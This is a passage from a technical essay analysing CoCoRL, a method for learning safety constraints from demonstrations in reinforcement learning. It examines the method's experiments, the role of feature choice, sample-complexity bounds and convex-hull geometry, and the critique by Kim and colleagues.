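Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with what they call an idealised imitation learning baseline, which can only replay demonstrated policies. For each new reward function, it uses the one with the highest return. A real imitation learner would have to estimate these policies from recorded behaviour and would make mistakes. The baseline is given the exact policies, so its performance is an upper limit on what real imitation of this kind could achieve. The comparison was not in the paper's first version, from May 2023, but was added in the March 2024 version, after Kim and colleagues had made their objection.

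Zahavy and colleagues study the same selection rule under the name "set-max policy". They describe it as in some sense the most conservative way to combine policies without doing worse than any single one of them, because its return always equals that of the best stored policy.

Lindner and colleagues ran the comparison in 10 × 10 gridworlds with twenty goal cells, which gave a reward, and ten "limited" cells, which constraints stopped the agent from visiting too often. They placed both kinds of cell at random. They also drew the rewards, costs and thresholds at random, redrawing the thresholds whenever no policy could satisfy them. The features were occupancies, so rewards and costs were both weighted sums of the features. The grids were small enough for linear programming to solve exactly, so a poor result can't be due to a weak search. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random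 seeds and reported the constraint violations and the average return, scaled so that the best safe policy's return is 1.

In the first test, the reward functions for the new tasks came from the same distribution as the demonstrators'. CoCoRL stayed safe and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew, and the idealised imitator performed exactly the same.

In the second test, the one that bears on the objection, Lindner and colleagues kept the grid and the constraints but drew a new set of goals. CoCoRL was safe again, and its plotted results again coincided with the imitator's. None of the baselines built on inverse reinforcement learning was safe in either test.

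CoCoRL's return here is the return of the best stored policy, so another demonstration can only raise it or leave it unchanged. In any single grid, the return rises in steps, each time a new demonstration suits the new goals better than all the earlier ones. Averaging over 100 grids smooths these steps into a curve. The return axis runs from 0 to 1 for new goals but starts at 0.7 for unchanged goals. This suggests that CoCoRL had more room to improve when the goals were new, although the plots also include the inverse reinforcement learning baselines, which may account for some of the difference between the axes.

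Summarising their gridworld results, Lindner and colleagues write that CoCoRL converges to the best safe solution. With new goals, that can happen only if some policy demonstrated for the old goals is also the best safe policy for the new ones, or very close to it. Their convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that the demonstrators' tasks and the new tasks come from the same distribution. The test's design may have helped by letting old and new goals overlap. If both sets of 20 goals are uniform draws from the 100 cells, an average of about four goals will be in both sets, and the chance of no overlap is below 1 per cent. A policy demonstrated for reaching one of the shared cells may also suit the new task well. The result would be less informative about a task whose goals all lay where no demonstrator had reason to go.

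In the third test, the demonstrations came from a grid in which the agent made a random move instead of the intended one a fifth of the time, and the evaluation took place in a grid without these random moves. CoCoRL remained safe, but the imitator broke the constraints.

Suppose a policy heads straight for a cell with a limit on visits, three moves away. If the random move is equally likely to be any of the five available (four directions and staying put), each step goes as intended with probability 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, and the agent completes the direct path 59 per cent of the time. In the new grid, without slips, it completes the path every time, so a policy that used to keep within the limit may now exceed it. CoCoRL avoids this by checking what each policy would do in the new grid, as in the example of denser traffic.

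The hull is still the same, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, no accepted policy can have a higher return than the best demonstration had in the slippery grid. An agent that never slips might safely get a higher return, but CoCoRL would reject the policy that achieves it.

### When the hull offers more than replay

Lindner and colleagues write that the imitator returns the same policies as CoCoRL when rewards and constraints are linear, but also that it is "not robust to changes in the evaluation task". For linear rewards in an unchanged environment, the second claim can't be right about returns, because the inequality at the start of this section holds for any weights **w**, whatever tasks the demonstrators were pursuing. The gridworld test with new goals is consistent with the inequality but not with the second claim. Lindner and colleagues note that they expected this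 result in tabular environments, which are small enough to list state by state.

The remark can be true if the reward depends on something the features do not measure. In the road example, suppose a task gives a point only when the driver speeds and follows closely in the same step. None of the three drivers ever did this, so replaying any of them gives a return of zero. But CoCoRL accepts every policy at (0.2, 0.2), including one that does both together in a fifth of all steps and so has a return of 0.2. The vertex argument doesn't apply because no weighted sum of the two features gives this reward.

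The hull also offers more than replay when a new task adds a known constraint. If the weights are again (2, 1) but roadworks limit speeding to at most 20 per cent of the time, Q breaks the new rule, and a program that has to replay one demonstration must fall back on P, with a return of 0.4. CoCoRL can add the rule to its constraints and choose the point (0.2, 0.2), which has a return of 0.6. The rule cuts off part of the triangle and creates corners that nobody demonstrated. A simple imitator could get the same return by tossing a coin each morning to choose between P and Q, but it would need a way to determine that mixing was worthwhile.

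### How much of the objection holds

Kim and colleagues describe CoCoRL as making the learner play a convex combination of the demonstrated trajectories. This description is too narrow, because CoCoRL also accepts other policies whose averages match those of such a combination. The difference does not affect the return on tasks with a linear reward in an unchanged environment, where a program that replayed its best demonstration would do just as well. The objection that such a learner "cannot meaningfully generalize" is a mathematical fact about performance on these tasks, and the gridworld results support it.

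The further claim that the learner "might therefore be extremely suboptimal on any new task" is right about how badly the learner can do. The program that had seen only P got nothing on a task where 0.4 was safely available, and the one with ten habits to choose from got a tenth of the best safe return. But "any new task" is too broad. A task can be new to all the demonstrators and still have one of their policies as its best safe solution, as happens for three quarters of the possible directions of **w** in the road example. The regret depends on how far the best demonstration falls short on the particular task, which the task's novelty does not determine.

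Other methods can have this weakness too. Kim and colleagues warn that the single-task version of their own method, which is given the expert's reward, unlike CoCoRL, can learn a constraint that "forbids *all untaken* rather than just *unsafe* behavior" and would probably generalise poorly to a new reward function. They attribute the problem to demonstrations that cover too few states, and their remedy is to collect demonstrations of many different tasks. More varied demonstrations also help CoCoRL, because a new demonstration outside the hull adds a corner, and the policy at that corner may suit the next task better.

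## How the choice of features decides what carries over

When a new reward is a weighted sum of the features that define the hull, CoCoRL can do no better than replay its best demonstration. In a driving simulation, however, it was able to drive straight across a junction after seeing only left and right turns, because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from fewer features than the reward used.

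### The crossroads experiment

The experiment uses highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator. A car approaches a four-way junction among other traffic and can accelerate, slow down and turn. Each reward function combines one of three destinations (left, right or straight on) with preferences about velocity and heading.

Nine features describe the drive. Four record hazards, with true limits of 0.2 for speeding, 0.2 for following too closely, 0.1 for leaving the road and 0.05 for collisions. The other five concern what a driver might want, such as a particular exit or a certain speed. Lindner and colleagues generated the demonstrations by optimising the car's driving for many reward functions under these four limits.

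Positions and speeds in the simulation are continuous, so linear programming can't give an exact solution. The program tries random settings of a driving controller, keeps those that do best on return and constraints, and draws new settings close to them. When the hull is small, every try may miss it. If they all do, the program falls back on a default controller that stops before the junction and stays there, which is safe but has a return of zero.

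In the first test, the traffic and the kinds of task matched those in the demonstrations. CoCoRL stayed within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations its returns were high. The idealised imitator, which replays the best demonstrated policy, did better. The hull contains all the demonstrated policies, so a perfect search would have done at least as well as the imitator. CoCoRL did worse because its search was imperfect.

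The second test changed the task. The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new reward favoured going straight on. CoCoRL again kept within the limits and earned a good return. The imitator was still safe because it replayed safe policies in unchanged traffic, but its return was much lower because none of those policies went straight on.

In the third test, the demonstrations came from traffic with very defensive drivers, and the evaluation used very aggressive ones. CoCoRL remained safe, but the imitator broke the limits. As in the earlier example of denser traffic, the stored policies no longer produced the same averages as in the demonstrations.

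The safety results include the runs in which the car stood still. The car was safe in those runs because the designers had supplied a controller they knew to be safe, not because of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues checked the other runs separately, and every policy the search found inside the hull was safe.

The evidence on returns is weaker than in the gridworlds because it comes from five random seeds instead of 100. The gridworld returns were also scaled so that the best safe policy scored 1, but nobody knows the best safe return at the crossroads. The second test therefore shows that CoCoRL beat the imitator by a wide margin, but not how close it came to the best safe return.

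### Nine features or four

Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four hazard features, citing simplicity. This choice determined the outcome of the second test.

In the theory, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) defines rewards and costs as weighted sums of the same *d* features, and the hull has all *d* dimensions. In the crossroads example, the rewards could depend on all nine features, but the hull had only four dimensions.

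A smaller version of the problem has two demonstrations and five features, of which only the last two are hazards:

| Behaviour | Left | Right | Straight on | Speeding | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated left turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Demonstrated right turn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| New candidate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the hull uses all five columns, the candidate is outside it, because any weighted average of the two demonstrations has a zero under "straight on" and the candidate has a one. A policy inside the hull must have a zero there on every trip, since a feature that can't be negative can average zero only if it is always zero. Where the demonstrations do not vary in some direction, Lindner and colleagues' implementation explicitly holds every new policy to the demonstrated value.

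If the hull uses only the two hazard columns, the demonstrations are the points (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and the candidate is halfway between them, so CoCoRL accepts it. The safety proof still holds if every cost depends only on speeding and close following.

A task might give 2 points for going straight on, plus points equal to the share of time spent speeding and the share spent following closely. A program that replays any one of the demonstrated policies gets a return of 0.2, while the candidate gets 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2.

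The vertex argument showed that a demonstration is always among the best policies in the hull. To see why it no longer applies, split the features into two groups. Let **h**(π) be the hazard averages of a policy and **g**(π) the averages of everything else. The return is then

$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf g(\pi)+\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h(\pi),$$

where **u** and **v** are the weights that the new reward gives to each group. The hull restricts only **h**. The second term still can't exceed its value for the best demonstration, by the same reasoning as before. The first term can take any value that the environment allows for a policy with acceptable hazard averages, so an undemonstrated policy may have the highest return.

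Some regret can remain even when only the hazard features are used. Suppose the true limits in the small example are 0.2 for each hazard. The best safe policy then goes straight on, with hazard averages of (0.2, 0.2) and a return of 2.4. CoCoRL's regret is 0.2, compared with 2.2 if it had used all five features. Its regret with the hazard features alone is zero whenever the hazard averages of the best safe policy lie inside the hull, whichever exit that policy takes.

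With all nine features, CoCoRL could at best have matched the imitator in the second test. The new reward was a weighted sum of the nine, so the best return in a nine-dimensional hull would have been that of the best demonstration, which is what the imitator gets. The gap between the two methods is therefore a rough measure of how much return CoCoRL gained because the designers left out five features. It is probably an underestimate, since the first test showed that CoCoRL's search loses some return. In the gridworlds, the hull used every occupancy, so CoCoRL had no such gain and the two methods tied.

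Leaving features out helps when the traffic changes, too. A nine-dimensional hull would also restrict average speed and heading to combinations that the demonstrators produced while driving among defensive drivers. In aggressive traffic, even a car that drives safely may be unable to match those combinations.

### What the designer has to know

By leaving the exit out of the hull, the designers built in the assumption that safety doesn't depend on where the car goes. The demonstrations don't show whether this is true. Two towns with the same crossroads could produce identical records even if the road ahead is an ordinary street in one and a one-way street coming towards the junction in the other. None of the recorded drivers in the first town needed that road, while those in the second stayed out of it because entering is forbidden.

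The program never goes straight on in either town if the exit is one of its features. Without that feature, it goes straight on in both, doing well in the first town but meeting oncoming traffic in the second. Some of the danger would show up as collisions, which the hull limits. But if the street is usually empty, the car may break the rule every day without a collision.

Leaving out a necessary feature is a more serious mistake than including an unnecessary one. Adding a feature can only shrink the inferred safe set, because a policy then has to match an average of the demonstrations on one more feature. An unnecessary feature can therefore reduce return, but it never makes the policy less safe. Leaving out a necessary feature enlarges the set, which may then contain unsafe policies.

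How unsafe they can be depends on how much the missing features matter. Suppose a cost gives the omitted features the weights **a**, and the hazard averages of a policy π match those of a mixture of demonstrations with weights λ_*i*. Every demonstration is within the threshold ξ, so

$$J(\pi)\le\xi+\mathbf a\cdot\Big(\mathbf g(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mathbf g(\pi_i)\Big).$$

The second term, the possible excess, grows with the weight of the omitted features and with the distance between the new policy and the demonstrations in those features. If going straight is only slightly riskier than turning, with a weight of 0.01, the excess is at most 0.01. For the one-way street, the weight is 1 and the threshold is zero, and the car exceeds the limit by as much as it could. The designer can't calculate this excess in advance, because a designer who knew the weights would have included the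 features.

A designer can use a feature that records the hazard itself instead of the exit. A feature that counts driving past a no-entry sign would be zero for every demonstration in both towns, so the program could go straight on in the first town but not in the second. This feature carries over to junctions that nobody demonstrated, while a feature for "straight on" only identifies a place. The vet's van needed the same kind of feature, one that recorded contamination instead of roads, but in both cases somebody had to think of the hazard before a feature could record it.

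Lindner and colleagues write that CoCoRL's two main limitations are that it needs safe demonstrations and, in environments too large to list state by state, suitable features. They leave learning such features from data to future work, and in the first version of their paper they predict that this problem will matter more as the method moves to more complex applications.

### What counts as having been seen before

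Kim and colleagues summarise CoCoRL as assuming that "any unseen behavior is unsafe". This could mean at least four different rules, depending on whether a program checks for new behaviour by comparing whole runs, occupancy measures, single state-action pairs, or a few chosen features.

The example of the vet's van shows how much the rules differ. The demonstrated routes are west then east, and north then south. The chosen feature in the last column counts visits to the healthy herd by a contaminated van, so the state there has to record whether the van is contaminated. In the other columns, the state is just the van's location.

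| Behaviour | Whole runs | Occupancy measure | State-action pairs | Chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between the two demonstrated routes | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Each road at random, half of all mornings | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| North, then east, every morning (harmless) | rejected | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| West, then south, every morning (spreads infection) | rejected | rejected | accepted | rejected |
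| A third road that nobody has used | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |

A program that compares whole runs can only choose among the demonstrated policies, perhaps at random. If each of those policies is safe, a random choice among them is safe for every possible cost, including costs that depend on the order of events and hazards nobody has thought of. The other rules lack this protection. It lasts only while the environment stays the same, as the imitator's failure in aggressive traffic shows.

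The occupancy measure covers every cost that depends on a single state and action, without anyone having to choose features. But it omits the order of events, so the program accepts the random policy that sometimes carries infection to the herd. The program also rejects the harmless spliced route and the third road.

A rule that checks only whether each pair of state and action has occurred also ignores frequency. On the long road from the earlier example, every step is in the same state, and driver Q sped 40 per cent of the time. Because speeding was demonstrated in that state, the rule lets the program speed at every step, far above the limit of 0.4. The rule can therefore be too lenient in familiar places as well as too strict in new ones. Papadopoulos and Vouros, who assume the rewards are known, try to balance caution and reward by finding a policy that makes the demonstrated runs likely.

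Only the program with a chosen feature takes the third road. It also accepts the north and east route and rejects both policies that carry infection to the herd, so it does better than the other three on this example. But if there were a second farm with sick cattle on the third road, and the designer's record of contamination covered only the first farm, the program would drive past the second farm and on to the healthy herd, and its count of contaminated visits would stay at zero.

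In a simulation like the crossroads, a car almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed. If the program compared exact states, almost everything it did would count as new. Someone must decide which states are similar enough to count as the same, either by hand or by training a network to do it. For continuous problems, then, even the rules that seem to need no features depend on such a choice.

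### How far each side is right

Kim and colleagues are right about a hull built from all the features that the reward depends on, and the imitator's low return at the crossroads shows how little return such a hull can allow. But CoCoRL doesn't have to use such a hull. With four features, it found a policy that no demonstrator had used and stayed within every limit, which choosing among the stored policies could not have achieved. The left-and-right experiment was already in the first version of Lindner and colleagues' paper, but Kim and colleagues do not discuss it in their criticism.

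CoCoRL carries over to a new task partly because of the features its designers chose, but Lindner and colleagues credit the algorithm. They write that imitation cannot learn a policy for a task missing from the demonstrations and that CoCoRL "does not suffer from this issue". It would have had the same problem with all nine features in the hull. The demonstrations showed how much speeding, close following, collision and leaving the road was acceptable, but they gave no evidence that the exit was irrelevant.

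Kim and colleagues contrast CoCoRL with their own method, which uses "the side information of a reasonable set of constraints". The four-feature hull also uses side information, because it assumes that safety depends only on four numbers. Kim and colleagues make a similar choice by hand in their experiments. To recover a speed limit for a simulated four-legged robot, they let the learned constraint depend only on the robot's velocity, and to recover a limit on where it could go, they let the constraint depend only on its position. With these restricted inputs, the learned constraints converged to the true ones.

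## How many demonstrations it takes to cover new tasks

When the reward is a weighted sum of the hull's features, CoCoRL has zero regret only if some demonstrated policy is also a best safe policy for the new task. The number of demonstrations this takes depends on how many different best policies exist and how often each is best for the demonstrators' tasks.

Lindner and colleagues answer the question for perfect experts in their Theorem 3. They assume that each demonstration is the best safe policy for its own linear reward, and that the demonstrators' rewards and the new one come from the same probability distribution. If the true safe set has *N* vertices, the chance of any regret on a new task is at most δ once the number *k* of demonstrations satisfies

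$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}$$

### Collecting the corners

In the road example, the true safe set is a square, and each corner suits one combination of tastes. A driver who values both speeding and close following goes to (0.4, 0.4), and one who dislikes both stays at (0, 0). Each demonstration shows one corner, and some corners appear less often than others. A new task requires one corner, drawn with the same odds, and the program has regret only if no demonstration has shown that corner.

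Let *P*(*v*) be the probability that a random task has its best policy at vertex *v*. All *k* demonstrations miss *v* with probability (1 − *P*(*v*))^*k*, and the new task needs *v* with probability *P*(*v*), so

$$\Pr(\text{regret}>0)\le\sum_{v}P(v)\,(1-P(v))^k$$

The sum is at most δ if each of its *N* terms is at most δ/*N*. A vertex with *P*(*v*) ≤ δ/*N* meets this condition for any *k*, because new tasks seldom need it. Some demonstrator soon reaches any other vertex, so its term shrinks as *k* grows and is less than (1 − δ/*N*)^*k*. Requiring this bound to be at most δ/*N* gives the formula in the theorem.

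If each of *d* features has its own limit, the safe set is a box with 2^*d* corners. For δ = 0.1, the theorem shows that 349 demonstrations are enough for three features and about 94,550 for ten. These numbers are far from necessary, because the proof assumes that each corner is likely to be needed for a new task but unlikely to appear in the demonstrations.

In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) study the same sum in a general setting. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw is of a kind not yet seen, such as a new species of fish from a pond. They prove that its expected value is at most *N*/(e*k*), where e ≈ 2.718. This bound cuts the required number of demonstrations by a factor of 12 for the smaller box and 25 for the larger.

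| For a 10 per cent chance of regret | Box in 3 features | Box in 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 1,024 |
| Enough by Theorem 3 | 349 | about 94,550 |
| Enough by the missing-mass bound | 30 | 3,768 |
| Enough if all corners are equally likely | 18 | 2,357 |

The missing-mass bound cannot be improved much. Berend and Kontorovich describe an unfavourable distribution in which every kind but one has probability 1/(*k* + 1). Under this distribution, with 1,024 corners, the chance of regret is still slightly above 10 per cent after 3,760 demonstrations.

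The program can estimate the missing mass without knowing *N*. The Good–Turing estimator, which Berend and Kontorovich trace to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is the share of draws whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 30 of 200 demonstrations are at corners that no other demonstration reached, about 15 per cent of new tasks will have some regret. The estimate does not measure the size of that regret.

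Lindner and colleagues' Theorem 6 replaces *N* with 2*N* in the formula and allows regret up to ε to account for errors in the estimated feature expectations. For the box in three features, this raises the number of policies required from 349 to 810.

### Tasks that the demonstrators never had

The most important condition in Theorem 3 is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. Suppose some drivers in the road example want to save time, others want to save fuel and the rest want neither, but nobody wants both. Their demonstrations are all at Q, P or O. A new task that rewards both habits equally still has a regret of 0.4, even after a million demonstrations. The theorem still holds because such a task has probability zero under the demonstrators' distribution.

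A milder mismatch can also leave a high chance of regret. Suppose one demonstrator in a thousand wants both, but half of all new tasks do. After 100 demonstrations, the chance that nobody has shown the fourth corner is 90 per cent, so the chance of regret on a new task is about 45 per cent. If new tasks were like the old ones, the missing corner would add less than 0.1 per cent to the chance of regret. Even if the other three corners are already in the records, it takes 1,609 demonstrations to bring the chance of regret down to 10 per cent.

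The sum above can be adapted to new tasks that differ from the demonstrated ones. The factor *P*(*v*) in front becomes the probability that a new task needs *v*, while the *P*(*v*) inside the brackets still describes the demonstrators. If no corner is more than *C* times as common among new tasks as among old ones, the missing-mass bound becomes *CN*/(e*k*), so *C* times as many demonstrations are enough to restore the original bound. If new tasks need a corner that the demonstrators never visit, no finite *C* exists.

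This applies to the crossroads too. Lindner and colleagues write that their approach would also work with all nine features in the hull, but that it "needs more (and more diverse) samples". If every demonstration turns left or right and the new task is to go straight on, only more diverse samples would help.

### How large the regret is

Theorem 3 counts any regret as a failure. If each task in the box with ten habits rewards or penalises every habit equally strongly, and all combinations are equally likely, it takes 2,357 demonstrations for a 90 per cent chance that at least one suits the new task exactly. For the same chance that at least one is wrong about no more than one habit, 214 are enough, and for no more than two habits, 41 are enough. Each wrong habit lowers the return by 0.4 if the limits are the same as in the road example.

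Lindner and colleagues measured return in small experiments designed to isolate the geometry. The environment has a single state, the discount factor is zero, and each action is a point in *d*-dimensional space that serves as its own feature vector. They drew the reward and constraint weights at random from the unit sphere, set every threshold to 1 and found the best actions by linear programming.

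Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL never returned an unsafe action. Its return was good after a few demonstrations and eventually approached the best possible. It needed more demonstrations in spaces with more dimensions, but the number of constraints made no noticeable difference.

Lindner and colleagues say the weak effect of the constraints is consistent with Theorem 3. The effect does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. They say that *n* constraints on *d* features typically produce on the order of *n*^⌊*d*/2⌋ vertices, so with ten features, doubling the constraints can multiply the number of vertices by 32.

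A likely explanation is that extra constraints create many vertices close together, so missing one of them lowers the return only slightly. In these experiments, the safe set approaches a ball of radius 1 as the number of constraints grows. The number of vertices then grows without limit, and so does the number of demonstrations Theorem 3 requires. But in a three-dimensional ball, a random optimal demonstration has a 5 per cent chance of earning at least 90 per cent of the best return on a new random task, so 45 demonstrations give a 90 per cent chance that at least one does. The number of features still matters a great deal, even when the number of constraints doesn't, because the same calculation in ten dimensions gives about 29,000 demonstrations.

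### Experts who are only roughly optimal

Real drivers do not find the exact best policy. Theorem 4 of Lindner and colleagues replaces perfect experts with Boltzmann-rational ones, who choose among safe policies at random but favour those with higher returns. The probability density of a policy π is proportional to exp(β*G_r*(π)). With β = 0, the expert picks any safe policy with equal density, and as β grows the choices concentrate around the best one. The theorem states that the chance of any regret is at most δ after

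$$k\ge\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log\big(1-\exp(-\beta d/(1-\gamma))\big)}$$

With β = 1, *d* = 4, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a box with 16 corners, the bound is about 1.2 × 10^18 demonstrations. The supporting lemma is stated with *d*, but the last line of its proof has *d*², which would raise the bound to about 10^70.

The bound also wrongly increases with β, so better experts would have to give more demonstrations. At β = 0 the bound is zero, which would mean that drivers who choose safe policies at random cover every task without any demonstrations.

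The cause is a step in that lemma that treats a probability density as a probability. A density is probability per unit of area, so it can exceed one. In the road example, the true safe set has an area of 0.16, so an expert who chooses uniformly from it has a density of 1/0.16 = 6.25 at every point. But the probability of choosing exactly (0.4, 0.4) is zero, because a single point has no area. The lemma gives a positive lower bound for the density, and the theorem then uses that bound as the probability of hitting a vertex.

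The stated result is therefore false if the experts' choices are spread continuously over the safe set. With probability one, every demonstration misses the corner by some amount, so a task whose best policy is at that corner has some regret however many demonstrations there are. The argument can be repaired if the experts choose from a finite list of policies that includes the corners, but the bound must then also depend on the length of the list.

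The theorem's other conclusion, that average regret tends to zero, still holds for continuous choices. As demonstrations accumulate, the nearest one to each corner gets closer, and regret shrinks with the remaining distance. In the square with uniform choices and a reward of (1, 1), the regret exceeds ε only if every demonstration misses a small triangle at the corner, whose area is ε²/2. With *k* demonstrations, the probability of this is (1 − ε²/0.32)^*k* for ε up to 0.4. Getting within 0.04 of the best return of 0.8 with 90 per cent probability takes 460 demonstrations, and getting within 0.02 takes 1,841. If all four corners were equally likely, nine demonstrations from perfect experts would be enough to include the exact corner with the same probability.

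Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, studies this problem in any number of dimensions, measuring how far the hull of random points falls short of the full set in a given direction. If the direction is a unit vector of reward weights, this shortfall is the regret for that reward. For points drawn uniformly from a polytope, he cites a result that the shortfall averaged over all directions shrinks like *k*^(−1/*d*). At that rate, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many demonstrations with four features and 1,024 times as many with ten.

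Boltzmann-rational experts give the same rate with a different constant because, by the lemma, their density is never below a fixed fraction of the uniform density. If each step scores between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the fraction is at least exp(−β/(1 − γ)), or about 1 in 22,000 for β = 1 and γ = 0.9. This is a worst case, for experts whose preferences draw them away from the region that the new task needs.

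Brunel also bounds the regret in the worst direction, which matters if someone could choose the least favourable new task. There are few exact results for that case. *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric* (2024) derives the limiting behaviour for random points on the boundary of a polygon and notes that very little is known for general shapes.

### Hulls in many dimensions

A hull can contain nearly all of a safe set's volume and still allow large regret. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, 1992) studies the hull of randomly chosen corners of a *d*-dimensional cube. As *d* grows, the hull's expected share of the cube's volume tends to one if the number of corners exceeds about 1.213^*d*, and to zero if it is smaller. With 100 features, the threshold is about 240 million corners out of roughly 10^30.

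But the best policies for linear tasks are at corners, and most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is far from any corner. If the demonstrations were 240 million random corners, the best one for a new task with equally strong likes and dislikes would typically match about 78 of the 100 habits. A program that measured its coverage by volume would badly underestimate its regret.

Round sets take more points to fill than boxes. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that for random points in a ball, the threshold is on the order of *d*^(*d*/2). This is 100,000 points for *d* = 10 and about 10^13 for *d* = 20, although the result is exact only in the limit of large *d*.

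The same geometry has caused a dispute in machine learning about what it means to generalise. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training data, and as extrapolation otherwise. They argue that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions.

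They base this partly on a theorem that they attribute to Bárány and Füredi (1988). In their version, a new random point in a ball is almost certain to lie in the hull once the sample exceeds about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points. But the 1988 theorem is about the chance that no point of the sample lies in the hull of the others. The chance that a new uniform point lies in the hull equals the hull's expected share of the ball's volume, so the threshold of Bonnet and colleagues applies instead. For *d* = 100, that threshold is about 10^100 points, rather than the 10^13 given by their version of the theorem. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, because the hull fills even more slowly than they say.

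Their experiments show the effect in real data. They took the internal representations that a trained image classifier computes, kept a random selection of the 512 dimensions, and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With ten dimensions, 90 to 95 per cent did, depending on the dataset, but with thirty only 0 to 14 per cent did, even though one of the training sets had a million images.

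They also found that data that vary along a single curve need exponentially more points if the curve bends through many dimensions. For CoCoRL, this means that adding features calculated from existing ones can still make the hull harder to fill. Adding an exact weighted sum of existing features does not have this effect, because it adds no dimension.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the relevant space is much smaller. He trained a second network to compress the 128-dimensional last hidden layer of an image classifier and found that four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. Most test images were inside the hull in that compressed space. He also found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. By contrast, *Over-parameterization*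 (2022) reports that image classification needs significant extrapolation even in a space of 64 features.

The dispute concerns prediction, where a model may still give the right answer for a point outside the hull. CoCoRL must reject such a point, so it can do less when its hull contains few new points. Compression would make the hull easier to fill, but Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is nonlinear. In his simplest example, points on an arc lie between two training points when he measures position along the arc, but outside their hull in the original space. A safety constraint that is linear in the original features need not be linear in the compressed ones, so a hull in the compressed space could include an unsafe policy.

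## Why no larger set can be certified from safe demonstrations alone

CoCoRL rejects every policy outside the hull of the demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner cannot certify a policy outside the hull if it knows only that the constraints are linear in the features and that the demonstrations respect them. Certifying a policy means guaranteeing that it is safe under every set of constraints that fits what the learner knows.

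Their Corollary 1 states that for every policy π outside the hull, there are constraints that all the demonstrations satisfy but π violates. There are also reward functions for which each demonstrator's policy is the best that these constraints allow.

### The proof

Suppose the real constraints are the sides of the hull. This is possible because each side is a limit on a weighted sum of the features, the form the method assumes for real constraints. The true safe set is then the hull, so all the demonstrations are safe but π is unsafe. A program that accepted π would break a real limit, even though the demonstrations contained no evidence against π.

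Lindner and colleagues do not name the demonstrators' rewards in their proof, but a reward of zero for every step works, because it makes all policies equally good. Real drivers do have preferences, and a demonstration at a corner of the hull does not require a zero reward, because some reward always makes that corner better than every other point in the hull. A demonstration in the interior, such as (0.1, 0.1) in the triangle with corners O, P and Q, does require a zero reward, because a weighted sum of the features can reach its maximum there only if it has the same value throughout the triangle.

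The program could not certify more even if it were given the demonstrators' rewards and a guarantee that every demonstrator was a perfect expert. A perfect expert's policy is the best in the true safe set. The hull is part of that set and contains the expert's policy, so the policy is also the best in the hull. The hull could therefore still be the whole true safe set, whatever the rewards are.

### A square or a triangle

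In the road example, the true safe set is a square, because each habit has its own limit of 0.4. Suppose the same three drivers, with the same tastes, also live in another town, where both habits count towards a single allowance of 0.4. The true safe set there is the triangle with corners at O, P and Q.

| Driver or task | Weights (speeding, following closely) | Best policy with separate limits | Best policy with a joint limit |
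|---|---|---|---|
| O | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| P | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) |
| Q | (1, −1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| New task | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | any point between P and Q |

All three drivers behave identically in the two towns, and each is a perfect expert in both. The policy (0.4, 0.4) is safe in the first town but uses twice the allowance in the second. A program that has only the three demonstrations, with or without the drivers' weights, must give the same answer in both towns, so it cannot certify (0.4, 0.4) as safe.

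The choice also involves a trade-off between regret and exceeding the allowance that no method can avoid. Suppose the program picks a policy in the square whose two shares add up to 0.4 + *v*. On the new task, the policy has regret 0.4 − *v* if the limits are separate and exceeds the allowance by *v* if the limit is joint. These two amounts always add up to 0.4. CoCoRL sets *v* = 0, so its policy never exceeds the allowance but has regret 0.4 if the limits are separate. Picking *v* at random doesn't help, because the averages also add up to 0.4.

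Kim and colleagues' complaint that unseen behaviour counts as unsafe therefore applies to every method that promises safety on the same information.

### What perfect experts reveal about unsafe policies

Optimal demonstrations do not enlarge the certified set, but they can show that some policies are unsafe. Suppose speeding is the only feature, and two perfect experts, neither of them indifferent to speeding, speed for 10 and 40 per cent of the time. The expert at 40 per cent must like speeding, since otherwise the other expert's policy, which is also safe, would have been a better choice. An expert who likes speeding would do more of it if that were safe, so every share above 40 per cent is unsafe. By the same reasoning, the expert at 10 per cent dislikes speeding, and every share below 10 per cent is unsafe.

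In general, the program extends the lines that run from the other demonstrations to demonstration *i*, and looks at the region beyond. A policy π is in this region if

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbf f(\pi_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}\alpha_j\big(\mathbf f(\pi_i)-\mathbf f(\pi_j)\big)\quad\text{with every }\alpha_j>0.$$

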